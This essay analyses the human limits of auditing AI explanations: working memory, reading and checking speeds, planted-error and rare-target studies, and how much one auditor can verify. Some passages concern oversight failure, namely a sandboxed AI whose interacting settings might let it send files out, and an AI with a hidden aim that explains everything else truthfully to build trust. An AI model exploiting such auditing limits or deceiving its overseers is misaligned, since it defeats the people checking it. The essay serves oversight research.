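Judging an argument is very different from repeating a list. Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, has argued that the important limit concerns relations. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (1998), Halford, Wilson and Phillips proposed measuring capacity by the complexity of the relations a person can process, whereas earlier researchers had counted items.

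Halford and three colleagues tested a version of this idea in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) by asking people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. An interaction arises when the effect of one thing depends on another. If a drug's advantage over a placebo is larger for women than for men, treatment and sex have a two-way interaction. If that gap between the sexes is wider among old people than young ones, the interaction is three-way, and a correct description has to include treatment, sex and age. Halford's team chose such problems because people can't easily break them into smaller ones, so the number of variables in the interaction is close to the number a person has to consider together.

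Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The participants were academics used to interpreting this kind of data, according to *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), a blog post that quotes an announcement of the results. Halford's team concluded that people cannot process more than four variables at once.

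This was only one experiment with one kind of material, and even academics seldom meet five-way interactions, so lack of practice may explain part of the failure. Halford's four also does not necessarily confirm Cowan's, because Cowan counted chunks that people could hold, while Halford counted variables that they could relate to one another. The matching fours may be a coincidence, as Miller suspected of the sevens. Still, both estimates are low, and Halford's task is much closer to what an auditor does.

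In a University of Queensland news release (2005), researchers warned that an overloaded worker may simplify a task by leaving out some aspects, and may then make the wrong decision. They considered the danger greatest under time pressure and in unusual combinations of circumstances. They also reported that people's confidence fell along with their performance as the problems became more complex. Feeling unsure can therefore be a useful warning to an auditor, though one who has already dropped two conditions from the problem may feel quite sure.

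### Two explanations of equal length

Suppose an explanation of 1,000 words, or about 5,000 bits, accounts for the change in a charity's bank balance over a year by going through 20 transactions, with 50 words on each. At each step the auditor works out a new balance from the balance so far and the next transaction, and can then forget both of those figures. She never needs to hold more than about three things in mind. An account of 200 transactions would take her ten times as long, but no step would be harder.

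The second explanation concerns an AI system that a company is testing in a closed environment. Staff can switch eight settings on or off, and the company claims that no combination of them allows the system to send a file to the outside world. The text describes each setting in about 125 words. The settings interact, so the auditor can't check them one at a time, as she did with the transactions. For example, switching off the network filter does no harm if the system cannot run code, unless another program will run any code that the system leaves in a shared folder. Even then, it does no harm if staff have to approve each file first. The auditor therefore has to consider four settings before she can say anything about the filter, and the other four may also matter.

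Eight settings with two positions each have 2⁸, or 256, combinations. With pen and paper, the auditor can check them one by one. At a minute each, this takes a little over four hours, though she can read the explanation in about four minutes. Each additional setting doubles the number of combinations. With 20 settings, the explanation would grow only to 2,500 words, but there would be 1,048,576 combinations, and checking them at the same pace would take about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work.

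The count assumes the worst case, in which every setting might affect every other. If the settings interacted only in pairs, she would have 28 pairs to examine and never more than two settings to think about at once. A good author can often structure the explanation to make this possible. For example, if the company first proves that no program outside the system ever runs files from the shared folder, she can check that proof separately and then rely on its conclusion. This makes the explanation longer but easier to verify. If the settings really do all interact, the explanation can't be rewritten this way, and dividing the settings among several people doesn't remove the difficulty either.

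Working memory thus limits how many parts of an explanation can depend on one another at the same step, but has little effect on how long the explanation can be. An auditor can't tell from a document's word count alone how many parts they will need to hold in mind at once.

### Whether expertise removes the limit

A chunk can be of any size, so if an expert could treat a whole subsystem as one chunk, a limit of four chunks would hardly restrict what they could hold in mind. Memory contests are probably not evidence that working memory can hold such large chunks. The LessWrong post *one minute every moment* discusses Andrea Muzii, who memorised 630 random digits in five minutes, and estimates that this took at least 2,016 bits of working memory, or 288 bits per chunk if there were seven chunks. One commenter doubted that the whole number was ever in Muzii's working memory at once, because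 some contestants rely on an imagined walk instead. If the commenter is right, as seems likely, Muzii stored about 7 bits per second in long-term memory, which is between the champions' rates for binary digits and for playing cards.

Large chunks also take a long time to acquire. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated in 1973 that a chess master needs about 50,000 chunks or more, although Dennis Holding, a critic of their theory, thought that too many. Simon and Chase suggested that a high level of expertise takes about 10,000 hours of practice, spread over ten years. In their theory, people learn a new chunk in about 8 seconds, so learning 50,000 would take only about 110 hours. Presumably most of the ten years is spent seeing the patterns often enough to remember them and learning how to respond to them. The 8-second figure suggests that an auditor new to a system could learn its vocabulary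 and common patterns during an audit of a few weeks, but learning to recognise when one of those patterns is wrong would surely take longer.

Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed in 1995 that experts also have a long-term working memory. They argued that skilled people store information in long-term memory so that they can retrieve it almost at once, which lets them work with far more than four items. Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson, in *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, treat understanding text as an expert skill of this kind, which would explain how people can follow a long novel. But they also say that experts have this resource only in their own domain. A rival theory holds that experts have learned templates with slots they can fill quickly. Delaney (2018) reviewed both theories, found shortcomings in each, and called for models of long-term working memory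 that make adequate predictions. It is therefore hard to say how much long-term working memory would help a particular auditor with a particular document.

An accountant reading accounts, or a mathematician reading a proof in her own field, probably benefits a great deal from chunking, because the four chunks she can hold in mind are then large, well-organised ideas. The same person reading an explanation of a new AI system may have to start with small ones. Chunking also makes mistakes easier to miss, because a person handles a chunk as one unit by not looking at its parts. An engineer who recognises "a standard login check" and moves on will miss the one line where this check departs from the standard. To examine that line, she has to unpack the chunk, and its parts then take up room in working memory again.

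### What paper and screens extend

Auditors work with the document in front of them and make notes, draw diagrams and keep spreadsheets, so they can store almost unlimited information outside their memory. They can write down an intermediate result and return to it a week later, which makes the chain of 20 transactions trivial and the 256 combinations merely tedious.

Halford's participants could also see the interactions, displayed as graphs, and they still did no better than chance when five variables interacted. Paper helps with interacting conditions only when the auditor can divide the problem into steps that each involve a few of them. Finding that division also takes reasoning, and a mistake in it may be harder to spot than a mistake in any one case.

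An auditor can easily compare page 3 with page 40 once she suspects that they disagree, but usually nothing in the document marks which pages conflict. If a report makes 200 separate claims, there are 19,900 pairs of claims, and comparing every pair at a minute each would take more than 330 hours. In practice, whether she notices a conflict when she reads page 40 depends on how much of page 3 she still remembers days or weeks after reading it.

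### Retention over a long audit

The best-known estimate of how fast people add to long-term memory is about two bits per second, from the psychologist Thomas Landauer. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), he used rates of learning and forgetting, and analyses of how much a person must know to perform certain tasks, to estimate that a normal adult remembers roughly 10⁹ bits.

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how Landauer obtained the rate. He used experiments by himself and others in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words and short passages of music. Minutes to days later, they took tests, such as true-or-false or multiple-choice, with questions that people could answer even from a vague memory. Often another group who had never seen the material took the same test, and the difference between the scores showed how much the first group had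 learned rather than guessed. Landauer converted the difference to bits and divided by the study time. The result was close to two bits per second for every type of material.

Mistakes in recognising pictures can be converted into bits by assuming that the brain gives each picture a random code. A person will wrongly "recognise" a new picture whenever its code matches one already stored. Longer codes match less often, so the rate of mistakes indicates how long the codes would have to be. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, report that Landauer's estimates were between 10 and 14 bits per item, and that estimates from two later studies of recognition memory fell in the same range.

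Still, Merkle thinks the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of ten. *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) criticized Landauer's methods, and he replied with a paper whose title narrows the claim, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). According to *Graceful forgetting* (2025), other calculations of the brain's capacity and of the information that reaches it over a lifetime have given wildly different answers because both quantities are hard to define. The total also depends on what one counts. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an English-speaking adult has learned 12.5 million bits about the language itself, with a range from 0.8 to 41 million. Spread over 18 years, this is under 2,000 bits a day, whereas two bits per second for 16 waking hours would make about 115,000. Both figures can be right, since people learn a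 great deal besides language.

With that caution, an auditor reading at an ordinary speed takes in about 20 bits per second and would retain about a tenth of them. A report of 100,000 words contains about 500,000 bits and takes seven hours to read, so at Landauer's rate she would retain 50,000 bits. If the rate is wrong by a factor of ten, she retains either a hundredth of the report or all of it, though retaining all of it seems implausible. Audits also last longer than the few days the experiments covered, so she would probably forget more.

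A tenth may be enough for her to remember that page 3 mentioned safety incidents, because Landauer's figure includes memories just strong enough to pick the right answer from a list. It is much less likely to be enough for her to remember that the count on page 3 was 14 when she sees 11 on page 40. She also can't know, when she reads page 3, that the number will matter later. To catch such contradictions, she has to write the numbers down as she reads, which slows her reading considerably.

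## Reading speed and checking speed

An auditor who writes down every number reads more slowly than someone reading for interest, and one who tests each claim is slower still. Estimating how much slower requires knowing the speed of ordinary reading, which psychologists overestimated for decades.

### How fast people read

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies of silent reading from 1901 to 2019, with 18,573 participants, and found an average speed of 238 words per minute. Brysbaert treats this as the speed for non-fiction, since most of the texts were non-fiction. The figure for fiction, 260 words per minute, comes from only 48 well-educated regular readers, recruited through friends, colleagues and social media, who timed themselves on the next book they read. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute.

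Word length accounts for the difference between the fiction and non-fiction speeds. Words average 4.6 letters in English non-fiction and 4.2 in fiction, and multiplying 238 by 4.6/4.2 gives 261. For any English text, Brysbaert proposes multiplying 238 by 4.6 and dividing by the text's average word length. Words in his own article average 5.1 letters, so he expects people to read it at 215 words per minute. People probably read technical reports no faster than that.

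At five bits a word, 238 words per minute is about 20 bits per second, which is the reading rate given earlier and twice Zheng and Meister's figure of 10. The range of 175 to 300 words per minute corresponds to 15 to 25 bits per second. Nearly all of the studies tested comprehension afterwards, but the questions were easy.

The older figure was 300 words per minute. In 1901, Edmund Huey reported speeds of 321 and 355 for twenty students reading single pages of an interesting novel. Miles Tinker later got just over 300 using easy 30-word paragraphs. Keith Rayner, whose reviews of eye-movement research many textbooks followed, published a table of ten skilled readers who averaged 308. Brysbaert traced those ten to a group who seem to have been undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two papers that Rayner co-wrote in the same period had more participants and reported speeds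 between 190 and 265. The figure of 300 was thus based on selective samples, simple texts and short tests. Short tests did not produce faster reading on average, but their results varied far more than those of long tests, so it was easy to find one with a high result.

Another source of the 300 was Ronald Carver's theory that readers switch between five speeds. He put memorising at 138 words per minute, learning at 200, ordinary reading at 300, skimming at 450 and scanning for a word at 650. If he were right, an average of 238 might be a mixture of people who were learning and people who were simply reading. Brysbaert's book readers provided a test, because they read for pleasure rather than to study. Their speeds formed a single cluster around 260, and only 11 of the 48 exceeded 300. Brysbaert found good evidence for only one change of speed, between reading for meaning and scanning for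 a particular word.

### Whether people can read faster

Auditing would cost less if auditors read faster, and commercial courses have promised faster reading since Evelyn Wood launched hers in 1959. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the evidence and concluded that readers are unlikely to double or triple their speed, say from 250 words per minute to 500 or 750, and still understand the text as well. Some speed-reading apps flash one word after another at the same point on a screen so that the eyes need not move. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Speed Reading Promises Are Too Good to Be True, Scientists Find*, eye movements take up at most 10 per cent of reading time, so removing them saves little, and the apps also stop the reader from going back. Reading speed is limited by recognising words and working out what they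 mean together. The most effective "speed readers" are good skimmers who already know the subject, so the text has a short effective length for them, in the sense used earlier.

Listening has about the same speed limit as reading. In *A Lingering Question Addressed* (2021), Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues had the same people read texts silently and listen to matched texts at several speeds. The participants read at an average of 269 words per minute. Speeding up the speech to 270 words per minute did not harm their comprehension, but at 315 it dropped steeply. This suggests that language processing, rather than the eyes, limits reading speed.

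Some readers can speed up without losing comprehension. Schwalm (2025), in *Is there a Speed-Accuracy Trade-off in Reading?*, paced readers through paragraphs line by line but let them look back. Native English speakers maintained their comprehension up to 360 words per minute and lost some at 405. Fluent readers of English as a second language lost comprehension after only moderate increases in speed. Schwalm argues that skilled native readers normally have spare capacity, and that the trade-off between speed and understanding is less strict than Rayner and his colleagues thought.

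In another experiment, more important for auditing, she gave German native speakers texts containing words that made no sense in context and raised each person's reading speed by up to half. Their general comprehension scores did not fall significantly, and they still slowed down at the odd words, but they spent less time rereading them as the pace rose. Someone reading a report quickly may therefore notice that something is strange, move on without resolving it, and still answer questions about the report correctly. Even if auditors could safely read 50% faster, they would save only about a third of the reading time.

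### Studying, and the checking factor

People read considerably more slowly when they expect to need the content later. In one experiment that Brysbaert reports, participants read texts at 189 words per minute when they were simply reading, but studied matched texts at 54, or about 4.5 bits per second. Studying therefore took 3.5 times as long. Other experiments measured study speeds from 39 to 171 words per minute, depending on the material, the test and whether anyone was watching. Memory champions learn random binary digits, which have no redundancy, at 4.9 bits per second, so the slower students absorb information at close to the champions' rate.

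Most of the extra time goes on rereading. Jukka Hyönä and colleagues tracked students' eye movements as they read a text they would have to summarise. The largest group read straight through at 231 words per minute, and their summaries scored 77 per cent. A second group also read straight through, but at 133 words per minute, and scored lowest, at 66 per cent. The best summaries, at 83 per cent, came from students who were just as slow overall but kept returning to the places where the text introduced or summed up a topic. Reading slowly did not help on its own, although the slow straight-through readers may have been weaker readers.

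People studying a text still assume it is true, but an auditor has to find out whether it is, and the time this takes needs its own measure. The checking factor, c, is how many times longer an expert takes to check a text than to read it. If a memo takes four minutes to read and 40 minutes to check, c is 10. The factor is only meaningful alongside how many errors the check would catch, since anyone can bring c down to 1 by reading the text without checking it. Mathematics, software and medical research provide some evidence about both c and the number of errors caught.

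### Mathematicians checking proofs

A mathematical proof comes as close as any explanation to containing everything needed to check it. The reader needs no outside data, and in principle each line follows from earlier ones or from known results. In practice, authors leave out steps they think readers can supply. Inglis and Alcock explain in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012) that the reader therefore has to notice whether each step needs a justification, work out which one the author had in mind, and judge whether that justification is valid.

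One eye-tracking study compared how research mathematicians and first-year undergraduates judged short purported proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on formulas. The mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between consecutive lines more often, as one would expect if they were trying to supply the missing justification between those lines. In an earlier study by Annie and John Selden, eight undergraduates working without help did no better than chance at telling valid proofs in number theory from invalid ones.

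Experts do much better but do not always agree. In 2008 Keith Weber gave the same four short proofs to eight mathematicians. They were unanimous about two, but one person dissented on the third and two on the fourth. The Seldens had earlier asserted, without testing any mathematicians, that their verdicts are remarkably uniform. Inglis and Alcock also found disagreement about short proofs. In 2013 they and two colleagues showed one argument from undergraduate calculus to 109 research mathematicians, and roughly a quarter judged it valid. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict even after seeing the objection that others had raised. More time would not have settled the disagreement, because the mathematicians differed over how large a gap a proof may contain.

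It is less clear how mathematicians spend their time on longer texts. Several of Weber's participants said they first read a proof through for the big picture and then return for the details, but none did so in the sessions he recorded. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, followed experts through entire research papers and also saw no evidence of skimming. This casts doubt on the hope that experts can save time by sampling a proof's outline first.

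Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, asked people to read proofs either to check them or to understand them, and found negligible differences in how they read. For short proofs, understanding and checking may be almost the same activity, since a reader who has supplied the reason for every step has largely checked the proof. Much of c in mathematics would then come from the work of understanding. The result may not carry over to other kinds of explanation, because a reader can understand the claim that 14 safety incidents occurred without knowing whether it is true.

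Estimating c for research mathematics requires an assumption about how long a referee works. A 20-page paper with the equivalent of 400 words per page has 8,000 words, which take 34 minutes to read at 238 words per minute. If a referee spends two eight-hour days on it, c is about 29. If the referee spends a full week, c is about 70. Neither seems excessive for a difficult paper, but a specialist who already knows the method could need much less time.

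### Programmers inspecting code

Software engineers have measured checking speed more systematically than anyone else, because they can compare what a review found with what testing found later. Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspection at IBM and described it in 1976. A team of typically four people prepares individually, then goes through the program together. He gave rates of about 125 lines per hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. In 1986 he lowered the meeting rate to about 90, with a maximum of 125. In one program of about 4,400 statements, inspections found 82 per cent of all the errors discovered.

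For every 1,000 lines, each member of Fagan's team spends 8 hours preparing and 6.7 hours in the meeting, a total of 14.7 hours, or 68 lines per hour. Calculating c also requires an estimate of how fast a person would read the same code without checking it. At 238 words per minute and about ten words per line, that is 1,430 lines per hour, so c is 21 for each person. At five words per line, c doubles to 42. People don't read code the way they read ordinary prose, so both values of c compare checking with a somewhat artificial standard.

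Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk examined the effect of review speed in 2009. Their data came from a training course in which developers reviewed their own designs and code, then recorded the defects that appeared in later stages. The two data sets covered 371 and 246 programs. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in the developers' ability. Developers who stayed at or below the recommended 200 lines per hour found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and slightly more than half of those in code. At that speed c is about 7. Because the developers were checking their own work, they knew the program well but were liable to repeat the misunderstanding that had caused the defect.

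The largest set of reviews comes from Cisco Systems, where about 50 developers carried out some 2,500 reviews over ten months, covering 3.2 million lines. Jason Cohen, whose company sold the reviewing software, published the analysis in 2006. Reviewers who went faster than about 450 lines per hour found fewer defects per thousand lines than average in 87 per cent of cases. Cohen recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The study is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained, and a reviewer may go quickly because a change is simple and has few defects. Kemerer and Paulk, whose design handles this problem better, found an effect in the same direction.

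These rates predate the tools that now write code, and organisations overwhelmed by AI-written code face the same arithmetic with far more lines.

### Reviewers and planted errors

Studies of proofs and code can include only the errors that somebody eventually found. Medical editors have avoided this problem by planting errors themselves. William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial, put 10 major and 13 minor errors into it, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average. Reviewers who recommended rejection found 39 per cent of them, and those who recommended acceptance found 17 per cent. Two-thirds of the reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

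The *British Medical Journal* ran two similar experiments. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues modified a paper to contain eight weaknesses. The 221 reviewers who responded commented on two of them on average, and knowing the authors' names or having to sign their reports made no real difference. Ten years later Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers, some of whom received training. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training had only small effects. Reviewers most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which is a standard item on reviewers' checklists.

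These results don't show that reviewers miss two-thirds of what matters in every paper, because a reviewer who has found three fatal flaws may see no reason to list six more when the paper will be rejected anyway. That explanation doesn't apply to the reviewers who recommended acceptance, who found the fewest flaws.

Nick Black and colleagues found that the quality of reviews for the same journal rose with the time spent on them up to three hours, but not beyond. A 3,000-word medical paper takes under 13 minutes to read, so three hours implies a c of roughly 14, or somewhat less after subtracting the time spent writing the report. Reviewers in the planted-error experiments found only a quarter to a third of the major errors, although a c of 14 would suggest a thorough check. Nobody measured how the time those reviewers spent related to their results, so some of them may have spent far less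 than three hours.

### How large the checking factor is

The table lists the estimates. Checking speeds for prose are in words per hour, and the comparison speed is 14,280 words per hour except for studying.

| Material and method | Checking speed | Reading speed | c | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a text for a test | 54 words per minute | 189 words per minute | 3.5 | Not a search for errors |
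| Code, near Cohen's upper limit | 400 lines per hour | 1,430 lines per hour | 3.6 | Unknown |
| Code, one reviewer | 200 lines per hour | 1,430 lines per hour | 7 | Slightly over half |
| Medical manuscript, three hours | 1,000 words per hour | 14,280 words per hour | 14 | A quarter to a third |
| Code, each member of Fagan's team | 68 lines per hour | 1,430 lines per hour | 21 | 82 per cent by the whole team |
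| Research proof, two days (assumed) | 500 words per hour | 14,280 words per hour | 29 | Unknown |

For expert checking of technical material, 10 is a reasonable round value for c, the ratio of reading speed to checking speed, though the true value for a given text could easily be three times smaller or larger. At c = 10, an auditor who reads at 20 bits per second checks at 2 bits per second, so a 1,000-word memo takes about four minutes to read and 42 minutes to check. Landauer's rate for adding to long-term memory is also 2 bits per second, but this is probably a coincidence, because c depends heavily on the text and the standard of checking.

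Within software, the methods with higher c found more errors, though the programs and people differed too much for a precise curve. The comparison with medicine suggests that time isn't the only thing that matters. Programmers can trace what a line does from the code itself, while a reviewer cannot see the patients and has to judge from the manuscript whether the trial was sound.

For claims about the outside world, c has no natural upper limit. METR's reviewers could read "none of 16" in seconds but could not fully verify it. Checking a claim that depends on an experiment may require repeating the experiment. The values in the table are for checking a text against itself and against what the checker already knows, so they are closer to a minimum.

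### Rare errors

The experiments with planted errors used texts with many mistakes, 23 in one manuscript, so readers had reason to stay suspicious. Most documents that reach an auditor have fewer errors, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed the effect in 2005 with a task resembling baggage screening, in which volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. The pictures were no harder when tools were rare, but people who seldom found one gave up on each picture sooner and answered "no".

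Some of the extra misses when targets are rare may happen because people press the response key too quickly. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct the answer they had just given, the extra misses mostly disappeared. Wolfe's group replied with harder searches, in which people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Correction helps people who saw the target but pressed the wrong key too quickly, not people who never saw it.

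Trained experts also miss more targets when targets are rare, even when the stakes are high. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic over several months, so that cancers remained as rare as usual. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Radiologists who saw the same 100 images in one set, half of them with cancer, missed 12 per cent.

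These are searches of pictures, while an auditor mostly reads sentences. But reading for errors has the same structure, because a person goes through many items, nearly all of them fine, and decides at each one whether to look longer. The exact percentages may not hold for auditors, but the tendency probably does.

### Declining attention

The longer people spend checking, the more they miss. Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and pressed a key when it occasionally jumped double the distance. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour, so most of the decline came early.

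Mackworth's task was far duller than an audit, and his subjects could not go back to a jump of the pointer they had missed, as an auditor can go back over a page. Code inspectors still report a similar decline. Fagan observed that teams found fewer errors after about two hours but recovered after doing something else, and he advised at most two sessions of two hours a day. Cohen, drawing on the Cisco data, advised stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

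Attention also lapses within a session. In a study that Brysbaert describes, researchers interrupted people after a sentence to ask whether their thoughts had strayed. They said yes for 42 per cent of the sentences in difficult texts, where checking matters most, and 36 per cent in easy ones. People whose thoughts had strayed were less likely to answer a question about the sentence correctly. In another study, students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter under observation and 69 minutes at home, but scored the same on a later test. Most measured reading speeds come from people under observation, so an auditor alone in an office may need twice as long for the same pages.

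### When the supplier is usually right

Suppose that an auditor has received a hundred explanations from one supplier and that 99 were correct. The next one has about a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The auditor checks it and finds nothing. Let p be the chance of an error before the check and d the chance that the check would detect it. If the check never raises a false alarm, the chance that an error remains is

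p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 1 per cent and d is one-third, about what the medical reviewers achieved, the remaining chance of an error is 0.67 per cent. The check raises the auditor's confidence only from 99 to 99.3 per cent, so nearly all of that confidence comes from the supplier's record. A d of 0.9 would cut the remaining chance to 0.1 per cent, but the experiments on rare errors suggest that d is likely to be lowest for suppliers like this one, whose errors are rare.

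If 99 in 100 of a supplier's claims are correct, an auditor who approves them all without reading them will be right 99 times in 100. The share of correct verdicts therefore can't distinguish careful auditors from careless ones. The supplier's record may also be inflated, because errors that nobody caught are counted as correct. And the record is a poor guide when the supplier has a reason to be wrong about one particular thing. An AI system with a hidden aim might explain everything else truthfully, so a long run of correct explanations would be weak evidence that its explanations related to that aim were true.

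*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) considers reviewers who examine V items, each with a chance p of containing an error, and who catch each error with probability d. On average, they detect Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d). Only the detected errors appear in the records, so when their number falls, a manager cannot tell from the count alone whether the supplier has improved or the reviewers have become less attentive. Naito also cites evidence from patent offices, where promoted examiners get fewer hours for each application. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

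An auditor can miss more errors after a supplier becomes more reliable. Suppose a supplier makes 100 errors in 10,000 claims and the auditor misses 16 of them. The supplier then becomes ten times as reliable and, because its work is now so useful, provides ten times as many claims for the auditor to check. There are still 100 errors, but they are now one in a thousand claims. If the auditor's miss rate rises to 30 per cent, as miss rates did when the tools in Wolfe's pictures became rarer, 30 errors get through.

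The only direct way to learn d is to plant errors and see how many the checkers find, as the medical editors did. Airports do this routinely with software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of ordinary bags, and the screener finds out afterwards whether a threat was real. In a trial of this idea, Wolfe's group gave people short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback, and they missed fewer rare targets when they went back to work. An audit team could plant false claims in a copy of the document it is checking, but it would need somebody who could write convincing errors, and each one would take time that the team might have spent on real errors.

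## How much one auditor can check in a day, a year and a career

Thorough checking finds more errors but takes more hours, and every audit has a limited number of them. A short argument turns the measurements of reading and checking into a limit on what one auditor can verify:

1. To verify an explanation, an auditor must take in all of it.
2. A person can take in only so much per hour.
3. Checking a text takes c times as long as reading it.
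4. The auditor has a fixed number of hours.

If all four statements are true, there is a largest explanation that the auditor can verify. With a reading speed of r words per hour, H hours of work and a checking factor of c, its length in words is

L = rH / c

An auditor who receives a text too long to check carefully by the deadline has to leave part of it unchecked, check all of it less carefully, or ask for more time. The maximum length depends on the auditor, the deadline and the standard of care. The same auditor could get through a much longer text if they accepted missing half the errors.

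*Leverage Laws* (Loosmore, 2026) gives nearly the same formula for people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks on their own. The time a person spends reviewing an agent's work equals the information in the review divided by the rate at which information passes between agent and person, multiplied by a factor for overheads such as switching between tasks and resuming work after an interruption. The checking factor c is broader because it also includes the work of testing each claim. Loosmore gives no values for his factor and lists measuring it as an open problem, so his paper supports the form of the calculation but none of the numbers.

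### From an hour to a career

At ten bits per second, a person takes in 36,000 bits in an hour. If the auditor spends six hours of each working day on the document and the rest on meetings, messages and writing, they take in 216,000 bits a day, or 27 kilobytes. A year of 220 working days, which leaves eight weeks for holidays, illness and training, comes to about 47.5 million bits, or 6 megabytes. Forty such years add up to about 240 megabytes. The home internet connection mentioned earlier, at 262 million bits per second, could download that in about seven seconds.

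Zheng and Meister make a similar calculation for a person who absorbs information 24 hours a day for 100 years, and arrive at about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. (They describe this person as working at the pace of a champion card memoriser, but they calculate with 10 bits per second. At the champion's 17.7, the total would be about 7 gigabytes.) The auditor's career total is about a seventeenth of theirs because a career contains 52,800 working hours and a century contains about 877,000 hours.

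Both sums extrapolate far beyond the measurements. The longest tasks in Zheng and Meister's table, typing and listening, last from minutes to hours, and the fast card memoriser worked for under 13 seconds. Zheng and Meister also think that people need the full ten bits per second only in the most demanding situations. Nobody has shown that a person can keep up that rate for six hours a day, 220 days a year, so the annual and career figures are upper limits that a real auditor would probably not reach.

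Reading speed sets a second daily limit, in words. At 238 words per minute, an auditor can read 85,680 words in six hours. With c at 10, the auditor can check 8,568 words in that time, about 17 pages of 500 words each. With c at 50, which is plausible for a difficult mathematical proof, the total falls to about 1,700 words, or three and a half pages.

| Period | Hours | Intake at 10 bits per second | Words read | Words checked, c = 10 | Words checked, c = 50 |
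|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1 | 36,000 bits (4.5 kB) | 14,280 | 1,428 | 286 |
| Day | 6 | 216,000 bits (27 kB) | 85,680 | 8,568 | 1,714 |
| Year | 1,320 | 47.5 million bits (6 MB) | 18.8 million | 1.9 million | 377,000 |
| Career | 52,800 | 1.9 billion bits (240 MB) | 754 million | 75 million | 15 million |

Six hours of close checking a day is optimistic. An auditor who kept to Fagan's limit of four hours a day for code inspectors would check about 5,700 words a day at c = 10.

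The 75 million words in the career row are the combined length of thousands of separate documents that an auditor checks over 40 years, most of which she has forgotten by the end. She could not verify a single explanation of that length, because by the last year she would remember very little of what she read in the first and could not notice contradictions between the two. The annual figure has the same problem and is best read as the combined length of several jobs.

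### Why the two budgets disagree

A person can read 85,680 words in a day, or about 428,000 bits at five bits a word. The intake ceiling for the same day is 216,000 bits, so a reader appears to take in about twice as much as the ceiling allows.

Ordinary reading takes in about 20 bits per second, twice the ceiling of 10, but the difference is within the error that Zheng and Meister allow. The conversion from words to bits is equally uncertain. At Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per character, a person reading 238 words per minute takes in 12 bits per second, close to the ceiling.

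The budgets therefore agree as well as anyone could expect, and the differences between them show how precise they are. A figure such as 8,568 words is a product, so it is no more precise than its least certain factor. If the auditor takes in 10 bits per second and c is 30, she checks about 1,400 words a day. If she takes in 20 and c is 3.3, she checks about 26,000. Everything between those two figures is consistent with the evidence, so the budgets are useful only for questions whose answer would stay the same if the budget changed by a factor of ten or so in either direction. For example, one auditor can't check ten million words in a month on any of these assumptions, but whether she can check 200,000 depends on which assumptions one picks.

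### Some familiar lengths

The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, has roughly 55,000 words in English. A person can read it in four hours, but checking it takes between six and seven working days at c = 10 and about 32 at c = 50. Tolstoy's *War and Peace* has roughly 580,000 words in translation. A full-time reader can finish it in a week, but a technical report of the same length would take about 68 working days to check at c = 10 and a year and a half at c = 50. The United States tax code, at about four million words, would take two years to check at c = 10 and more than ten at c = 50.

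These comparisons concern length alone, since nobody has to verify a novel and lawyers read a statute to apply it. They show that reading time is a poor predictor of checking time. An auditor needs several months to check half a million words, an amount that may seem manageable to someone who has finished a long novel in a week's holiday.

### How much time auditors get

Developers have given outside testers very different amounts of time. OpenAI allowed six months for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was now allowing days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* says testers sometimes had less than a week, which one of them called reckless. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model being tested as o3. OpenAI said that safety remained a priority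 and pointed to its automated tools and its testing of nearly final models. Both articles draw on the Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

More recent arrangements are longer. METR's review of the Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 took three weeks, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team that is due to spend four months inside OpenAI.

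An auditor's deadline is often the model's release date. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluations of o3 and GPT-5 under 16 April and 7 August 2025, the days OpenAI released those models.

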